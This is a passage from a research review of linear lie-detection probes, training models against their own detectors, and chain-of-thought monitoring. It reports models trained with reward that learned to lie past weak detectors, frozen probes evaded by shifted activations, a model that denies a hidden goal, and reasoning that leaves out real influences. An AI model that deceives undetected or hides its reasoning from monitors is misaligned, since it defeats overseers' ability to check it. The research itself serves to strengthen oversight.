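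The largest gain came on the data about pressure to contradict known facts, where a probe for lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one example of the generic probe's errors, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson, and the model admitted that the company had known about a software fault. The generic probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive, though a probe for overt lies did not. The generic probe may have flagged it because a loyal spokesperson would have denied the fault.

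Choosing the best probe in hindsight exaggerates the gain of 0.108, since the best of many probes on a data set will be partly lucky. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new data written for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight. A developer who knows which type of deception to expect can therefore get some of the benefit in advance. If the developer keeps that choice private, outsiders also have less to reason from, because they don't know which type the probe has to detect.

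The 16 probes found fewer than 16 separate places, since their scores fell into four groups, and within a group of six the correlations were 0.84 to 0.97. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a similar mixture of shared and specific directions in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on everything, so there was a general direction that narrow training had missed. The researchers removed that direction from the activations, found another general one, and continued until they had five perpendicular directions that all worked widely, a small number compared with the 8,192 components of an activation.

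The usual cosine can be misleading about whether two probes use the same place. The paper instead weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. If the two components vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, the cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because nearly all the variation is in the component on which the probes agree. Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. An outsider's guess therefore has to match the detector only in the dimensions where activations vary, and this model effectively had fewer than 100 of them.

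### What a model knows and how it presents itself

Role-play can be used to find a deceptive direction without labelled lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role and found the three principal components along which the roles differed most. In most cases, probes that used only these three components carried over to other data sets better than probes that used the whole activation, but they did worse on some pairs of training and test data sets where whole-activation probes already worked well.

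Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt the method for Llama-3.3-70B. The three-component probes transferred worse than ordinary ones, with an average AUROC of 0.639 against 0.732. A simpler detector averaged 0.916. It used a single persona direction, the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest roles. The roles included ten extra ones about admitting or denying knowledge.

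Much of that success came from the wording of the replies. One data set consisted of hazardous questions to which the model knew the answers, and nearly all the lies in it were denials of that knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 on this set without using any activations, and some random directions scored above 0.92. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies with the identical text "I do not know the answer." On these, the three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.73, within the middle 95% of random directions, which extended up to 0.733.

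They found a better signal by comparing what the model knew. They wrote 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and entered the same denials as its response to each. The knowledge direction is

*k* = *μ*(denial after a question it can answer) − *μ*(denial after a question nobody can answer)

The lies and the honest denials use the same words, so their wording cancels out. On these identical replies, this direction scored 0.793. It also scored above the random range on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (0.840 against 0.755) and barely above it on Qwen2.5-72B (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma-3-27B, for which the test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so part of the signal may come from the questions.

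So a lie about knowledge leaves at least two traces, one of what the model knows and one of how it replies, and a detector can use either. Neither is nearly accurate enough to deploy. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, the knowledge direction caught 21% of the lies in Llama, the persona direction caught 47%, and their sum caught 38%.

### When a probe learns the wrong label

The wording of a denial confounded the persona directions because it nearly always accompanied the lie. In the extreme case, when two labels agree on every training example, no amount of such data can show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game.

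The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then asks for the bit's value. The model should answer 1 if the user is an ally and 0 if the user is a rival. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone reveals nothing about the bit.

With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. A probe fitted to the bit on these trials gets exactly the same training labels as one fitted to the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are opposites. Suppose that one component of the activation is +1 or −1 according to the secret bit, and that a second, three times as strong, follows the prescribed answer. The mass-mean calculation then gives weights of (1, 3) from ally trials alone, and (1, 0) from both kinds together:

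| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score, fitted on allies | Score, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The probe fitted on allies is perfect with allies and exactly backwards with rivals, although the first component records the truth in every row. The reversal follows from the labels. On rival trials, the same scores must satisfy

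AUROC for the secret bit = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

Jayabahu found this pattern in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals and did so on every test trial. At the last layer, the probe fitted only on truthful contexts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of context scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second score shows that the activations still contained the information, but the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than a belief. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

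Aliasing makes a reversal possible but not certain. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

Refitting a probe can also make a model appear to hide the truth when it doesn't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions without changing its weights. On rival trials, a single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across all the wordings, while probes refitted for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. Refitting worked better in one case where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a frozen probe from the original game scored 0.282 and a refitted one scored 1.000.

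Probes trained on ordinary data have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on questions where truth conflicted with obedience. For example, it took a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the probes ranked the false answers as more truthful, most with an AUROC below 0.2. The remaining probe ranked answers backwards on other tests. In most training data, honest responses are also obedient, and the probes had evidently learned a good deal about obedience.

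Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which an instruction demanded the wrong answer, and labelling the responses by whether they were true. Their probe then scored 1.000 on the test of obedience. It also scored 0.976 at separating true from false answers given in the same role, when the model played characters such as a flat-earther. But on Gemma 4, a probe designed by Cooney and colleagues passed all three of the paper's tests for misleading correlations and still scored 0.171 on the role-play comparison.

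Negating a statement can expose this kind of confusion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B (about the fourth to the tenth), the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem. A developer who tested only positive statements would have seen no difference between the layers.

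A probe may therefore fail because it measured the wrong thing from the start, so its failure alone does not show that the model hid anything. The model may not have been lying at all. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly denying. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures in earlier studies, some of which may well reflect real changes in the models.

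Because of these mistakes, an outsider can predict a detector's location better from its training data than from its purpose. If every truthful example used to train a lie detector was also an obedient one, the detector may track obedience instead of truth. An outsider who knows about that overlap could anticipate the error instead of assuming that the detector tracks truth.

Even a probe that detects truth may be detecting a signal that is separable from the model's behaviour. Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma along the direction that had recovered the secret bit perfectly, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* similarly reports that pushing a smaller Llama along a general truth direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions increased it.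 Neither experiment removed the signal to see whether deception continued, so neither establishes that the signal is separable. But they give some reason to suspect that the directions that carry over best are not the ones that control behaviour.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The obvious remedy for misleading correlations is more varied data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in which a model either did or did not contradict something established earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on AI agents carrying out a user's task, some of which were secretly pursuing a second task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when they had used all the training data.

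This is consistent with the narrowing argument. Each additional source adds a condition under which the signal has to hold, but the worked example predicts a loss only under the original conditions. In new situations, such as these agents, a detector should improve as it stops relying on unstable components.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested more complex probes that weren't confined to one direction and combined activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. On most of the larger models this helped little, and all four probe designs scored within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, however, the complex probes scored 0.98, while a set of simple linear probes scored 0.89.

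The method also lets the developer choose where to read the signal, though not how the model represents it there. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question, such as whether the model did anything the user had not asked for. They enter "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and subtract one probe score from the other, which cancels much of the influence of the surrounding conversation. The signal's location is fully public because they released their data and trained probes, which anyone with the same open-weight model can reproduce. They did not test the probes against an opponent who used that knowledge.

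The broad training data did not make the probes reliable in every situation. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, a probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.75 and it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would probably have found nothing.

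## Training a model against its own detector

Nobody had trained the models in the previous section to avoid their probes. But an obvious further use of a good lie detector is to train the model until the detector stops flagging lies. The model may become honest, or it may keep lying in ways the detector misses. The training process is the adversary here, because it keeps whatever changes lower the detector's score.

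### Why a fixed detector is a fixed target

Suppose a linear probe raises an alarm when its score *z* = *w·h* + *b* is positive. To train against it, a developer can penalise the model by

penalty = max(0, 1 + *z*)

which is zero for any score of −1 or lower. The model can reach zero by giving up the unwanted behaviour. It can also get there if its activations move to the other side of the threshold while the behaviour continues, and the penalty is the same in both cases.

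This example shows three ways the activations can move. Suppose each activation has two components with independent noise of variance 1, and a frozen probe reads only the first, with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. Each change below lowers the average harmful score from 2 to −1, where an average case incurs no penalty, without changing behaviour.

| Change | Average harmful activation | Average harmless activation | Harmful cases flagged | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
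|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Shift | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | 16% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotation | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 16% | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Erasure | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After a shift, the frozen probe ranks cases as well as before, and only its threshold is wrong. After a rotation, the difference between the classes lies in a component that the frozen probe ignores, but a refitted probe finds it. After erasure, neither probe can separate the classes.

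How much information about the detector's location enters training depends on how the developer uses the score. If the developer differentiates the penalty through the probe, the gradient for every activation scoring above −1 is the vector *w*. Each training step then pushes these activations directly against the detector's direction.

If the developer uses the score only as a reward, or to label one response as better than another, training never receives *w*. The model has to produce a low-scoring response by chance, or the training data has to contain one, before training can make similar responses more likely.

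### Frozen and refitted probes compared

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the gradient method on harmfulness and honesty. For harmfulness, the researchers started with two models that answer most harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and the other was Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Each training step had four parts:

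1. The model answered eight prompts of the unwanted kind and eight of the ordinary kind.
2. The probe scored the activation at each token of the answers.
3. Training adjusted the model to reduce the loss given below.
4. The researchers either left the probe frozen or refitted it, using the changed model's activations on the original labelled texts.

The loss was

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + *z*ₖ) + *β* × KL

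The sum covers every probe in use. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary, harmless exchanges:

KL = Σ *p*(original) ln( *p*(original) / *p*(trained) )

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and about 0.22 if the original model gives two words 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The weight *β* was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The divergence term protects the model's general abilities, but it doesn't directly prevent evasion because it covers only harmless text.

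The researchers mainly compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features of the activations. The set raised an alarm if any probe fired. They refitted probes either by continuing from the current weights, which gave an "updated" probe, or by starting from scratch, which gave a "retrained" one.

With frozen probes, the probe part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the harmfulness of answers to 40 separate test requests, and the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted after training.

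| Probes used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
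| Sixteen, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The frozen probe failed because of a shift like the one in the example. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones were below the threshold, but the two groups were still easy to separate. Refitting moves the threshold back between the groups, so a shift lowers the loss only until the next refit, while changing the answers lowers it for longer.

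The last two columns hardly differ between frozen and refitted probes. A new probe could detect harmfulness in Llama with an AUROC of 0.90 whether the model had evaded its training probe or become much safer. A developer therefore can't conclude from a successful refit that the training worked. They have to measure behaviour separately.

Honesty also improved with updated probes. On 100 prompts from MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. These figures are probably a little high, because the same 100 prompts were also used to pick the best checkpoint from each run. But the gains of 16 to 28 points are well above the sampling error of about 5 points in each score.

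New probes fitted after the honesty training detected lies told on instruction, the kind the training probes had learned from, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. On MASK, a new probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. So the training made the model more honest in situations where probes detected lies poorly both before and after it.

### How the trained models answered

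The penalty defines what the model should avoid but not what it should do instead. The models trained against harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Llama, for example, treated a request about making a bomb as a question about cooking and gave a recipe. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and Qwen's answers remained coherent.

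These habits help explain why the models withstood the removal of refusal directions, which disabled refusal in an earlier section. The removal changed the harmfulness scores of models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the standard Llama's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. These trained models hardly ever refused, so the removal had little to act on. Models trained with retrained probes were less resistant, and harmfulness rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four.

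The models trained with updated probes also scored low under two standard attacks, but neither attack was adapted to this kind of training. The researchers note that earlier work has defeated similar defences with attacks designed for them, and they call their results a proof of concept.

Further training removed the new safety almost completely. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The probe training may have added a small change to a model whose refusals had been removed, and the fine-tuning may have overridden that change. The researchers didn't test this explanation. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could not rely on this kind of safety.

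### When the detector only supplies labels

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a less direct use of a detector. They imagined raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags it. Their data set contains about 65,000 pairs of responses, one truthful and one that contradicts facts from earlier in the conversation. They trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With these values, a simulated rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

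They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels with two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

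Suppose a group contains one undetected lie, one truthful response and two detected lies, with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −1. Their advantages are about 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96, so training reinforces the undetected lie more than twice as strongly as the truthful response. If the detector had caught all three lies, training would have reinforced only the truthful response. The result therefore depends on how often the model produces a lie the detector misses.

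Cundy and Gleave found a sharp change of this kind. When the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their responses. With more sensitive detectors, it produced mostly honest models. DPO models lied in under 25% of responses at realistic detector accuracies, and this rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. DPO models don't try out their own responses during training, so they had less opportunity to discover which lies the detector would miss.

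With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of responses, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Staying close to the reference model kept the trained model honest because the reference model was itself fairly honest, so a dishonest reference model would not provide this protection.

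In this experiment, the detector always read the original model's activations, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect it. The model could evade the detector only by changing its wording. Many of the lies that evaded detection still scored much higher than truthful responses, but below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, though with more false alarms.

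Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, checked whether training of this kind damages other probes. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five responses to each of a set of toxic online comments. A scorer then picked the least toxic response as the preferred example for DPO and the most toxic as the rejected one. The scorer was either an ordinary text classifier, a single probe, or a group of ten probes. After training, they tested probes that the training had not used and probes retrained on the finished model.

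| Scorer | Toxic responses after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | (none) | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. Training with each of the three scorers reduced toxicity, and probes remained more accurate after training on probe scores than after training on the text classifier's scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences may encourage the model to preserve the features the probe reads. If so, avoiding internals in training would not be enough to keep probes working.

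The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one small model and one training run. A retrained probe should do at least as well as a held-out one, so the 0.770 in the first row probably reflects measurement noise. Toxicity is also easy to recognise in the text itself, unlike deception. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic responses or merely stopped writing them.

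They also tried the gradient method with frozen probes while training the model on toxic comments. The penalty had little effect, as 35% of responses were toxic with it and 38% without it. The single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for such probes when training had no penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973. The model had apparently moved slightly away from the training probe without losing the signal.

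### Rewards read from an unchanged model

A developer can have the detector read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model whose activations training is changing. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes locate factual claims in the model's answers and estimate which are false. The model then reviews each suspect claim and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Another probe reads the frozen model's activations on the retraction or correction, and its score becomes part of the reward.

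The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing individual claims, and 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. With the same monitoring and inserted fixes, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations without training. Much of the benefit therefore came from running the detector alongside the model rather than from training against it.

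The main attraction of using probes to compute rewards is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having a larger model check every claim with web searches would have cost about $344,000. They used that larger model to label the examples for the probes, so the probes approximate its judgements.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to evade the reward probe. The probe worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen model's, and the trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague. But using a frozen model's activations doesn't guarantee this result. Cundy and Gleave's detector also used activations from an unchanged model, and the models they trained with GRPO still learned to evade it when it missed too many lies.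 Prasad and colleagues accept that with further training, their model might also learn to evade the probe.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think developers should never train on a model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He argues, as quoted in Byrnes (2026), that developers should train only on a model's final output. To detect misbehavior, they need tools that examine how the model reached that output, and training on the tools' readings teaches the model to defeat them.

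Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to forbid it for internals. Whether it does more harm than good is an empirical question. Some goals may also be easier to define in terms of internals, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda doesn't claim that developers should already use these methods on their most advanced models.

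He also argues that training usually follows the easiest available route, so a detector only has to be harder to evade than the unwanted behaviour is to give up. In the harmfulness experiments, shifting the activations was easier than changing the answers while the probe was frozen. Refitting the probe removed that advantage.

Critics replying to Nanda's post focused on the need for a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check for deception in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. If the developer has also trained on the activations, finding no deception there could mean either that the model is honest or that it has learned to hide its deception. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many methods, and that others may still work if linear probes fail. One critic also worried that companies may adopt a useful method unless someone has already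 shown that it leads to concealment.

Nanda was more worried about regularly retrained probes than frozen ones. He expected that a new probe could still read the signal after training against a frozen probe, but that repeated retraining would eventually produce a model that probes could not read. The results with refitted probes count against this worry over short training runs (50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty), but they don't show what would happen over thousands of steps. Even in the short runs, retraining the probe from scratch made harmfulness harder to read in some later layers.

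Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward method for language models. He thinks the danger is smaller if the reward cannot directly change what the detector reads. But he adds that if a model happens to deceive without setting off the detector, the reward will still make it do so more often, which is how GRPO went wrong in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

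### What refitting shows

In the harmfulness experiments, the signal moved but was still present. The frozen probe missed the signal because it kept reading the same place with the same threshold. A new probe detected the signal with almost the same AUROC.

It is less clear how far the signal moved. By the end of training, the updated probes pointed up to about 90 degrees away from their starting directions. But probes can point in different directions even when the model hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples from one unmodified model, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Some of the rotation may therefore come from refitting the probes.

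Training may therefore leave an outsider, like a frozen detector, relying on an outdated location for the signal. The developer can correct for this because they have the changed model and labelled examples. An outsider with the weights can do the same, but one who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell that the signal has moved.

A successful refit is limited evidence that a probe can detect deception. In the harmfulness tests that produced the AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, the probes read activations while the model processed texts from an existing data set. The results show that the model still represented other people's harmful text differently from harmless text, but not that a probe would detect a harmful aim the model was concealing. A refitted probe can also learn a different label from the original, as happened in the earlier game with allies and rivals.

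Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a lie detector keep other monitors out of training and use them to check the result. This check is useful only if the held-out monitor could catch lies that the training detector misses. If only a few directions satisfy the robustness requirement, two linear probes will probably depend on the same ones, and a change that defeats the first may also defeat the second. A monitor that uses different evidence, such as the model's actions or its written reasoning, is a more independent check.

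## Chain-of-thought monitors: when reasoning has to appear in the text

A chain-of-thought monitor reads a model's written reasoning, along with other evidence such as the model's actions. If the monitor flags something suspicious, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or ask a person to review it. Korbak and colleagues note that when models misbehaved in tests, their reasoning often made this explicit, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack".

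Training helps explain this frankness. Developers mainly reward reasoning models for their final answers, so training shapes the reasoning only through how well it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

### Why long reasoning passes through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Later passes can reuse activations from earlier ones, but those activations only feed into higher layers. A result computed near the top of the network can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token in the next pass. If a chain of dependent steps is longer than the network is deep, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in the text.

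Suppose each layer can carry out one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the one before. A model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, would need at least 32 passes to complete 1,000 steps, and would have to write at least 31 tokens between them. Real layers don't divide the work so neatly, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that researchers have derived limits on how much serial computation a transformer can do without writing. In the paper's own experiment on grade-school mathematics, models with swapped reasoning traces lost their accuracy only once the problems became large, which is consistent with such limits.

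For tasks like these, written reasoning is a required signal, and the monitor loses nothing by having a predictable location.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, others may not be able to follow the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. But they also warn that the written reasoning on a hard task could look harmless because the incriminating part took place in the activations.

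Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity, as opposed to necessity. A monitor that depends on propensity can still catch misbehaviour, but harmless-looking text is then weak evidence of safety. A model might also stop writing out its reasoning if it learned that someone was reading, or if training penalised long reasoning. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the monitors' success came from necessity rather than propensity. It was also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Sabotage that takes careful planning probably does, but a system that people already trust with important decisions might do harm with very little reasoning.

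### Four levels of necessity

A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a task without needing to mention what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides necessity into four levels. In its example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details, and the monitor has to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

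| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to reach at once, and the text may only justify it afterwards. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can then take account of age in a single pass. |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor looks for | Age slightly biases the written reasoning and can't have its effect separately from it. |
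| 3 | A sustained run of steps about that factor | The model has to devote at least *m* passes in a row mainly to the patient's age. |

The same levels apply to a model that cheats on a programming task. The model may need to write at length to understand the problem and discover that it can't solve it honestly. But if the cheat is simple, the model can choose it without writing about it, so the cheat is only Level 1. A cheat reaches Level 3 if the cheat itself requires long planning.

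### Measuring what the reasoning leaves out

To judge whether written reasoning reveals an influence, a researcher first has to know how often the influence occurred. Bürger and colleagues estimate this by deleting one attribute, such as age, from the prompt and comparing how often the model gives the correct answer:

*R* = max(0, *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

monitorability = min(1, articulation rate / *R*)

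Here *p*₁₁ is the chance of a correct answer when the prompt includes the attribute and the model reasons in writing, and *p*₀₁ is the chance when the prompt leaves the attribute out. The articulation rate is the share of correct answers, when the prompt includes the attribute, whose reasoning uses the attribute rather than just repeating it from the prompt.

The numbers in this example are invented. The model gives the right diagnosis in 60% of attempts when it knows the patient's age and in 45% when it doesn't. Other evidence can explain at most 45 of the 60 points, so age must have influenced at least the remaining 15, which gives *R* = 15/60 = 0.25. If the reasoning uses age in only 5% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The table adds two more invented attributes.

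| Attribute (invented numbers) | Correct with it | Correct without it | *R* | Articulation rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60% | 45% | 0.25 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Hormone level | 60% | 12% | 0.80 | 72% | 0.9 |
| Family history | 60% | 50% | 0.17 | 40% | 1 |

*R* is a minimum, because the model might use the hormone level every time it is available, even though other evidence would sometimes have been enough. A score below 1 therefore means that the reasoning leaves out a real influence, one that Bürger and colleagues assume is large enough to deserve a mention. A developer learns less from a score of 1, because a model that cited every attribute in every case would also get it.

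To test Level 1, they add a third probability, *p*₁₀, that the model answers correctly with the attribute but without written reasoning. They count the reasoning as necessary only if this probability is below 1%. They also ignore an attribute unless removing it lowers the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts under each condition, random variation alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 2 of 10,000 comparisons.

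### Omissions in necessary reasoning

Bürger and colleagues tested two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models on three hard tasks with many possible answers. The models had to diagnose one of 10 thyroid conditions, diagnose one of 48 illnesses, or work out an Olympic athlete's sport from details such as height and country. Another language model judged which attributes each piece of reasoning used, and its judgments matched human labels 93 to 95% of the time.

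They found omissions in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses that the model could not have reached without written reasoning. An entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either in its reasoning as a basis for the diagnosis, so both monitorability scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over only the cases in which removing the attribute made enough difference to qualify, so they don't describe thyroid diagnoses in general.

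The model couldn't reach these answers without writing, so the text did more than justify a diagnosis the model had already made. But the attribute might still have affected the answer separately at the end, as in Level 1. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and fixed both the text and its activations up to the point where the model settled on an answer. They then inserted the attribute into the prompt and had the model answer immediately. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, which puts these omissions at Level 2 or higher.

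Several explanations are possible. The attribute may slightly bias many steps, or the model may use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without saying so. The model may also reason about the attribute internally without writing that reasoning down. Only the last resembles concealment, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. All the tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results are more a warning about the method than a measurement of how leading models hide misconduct.

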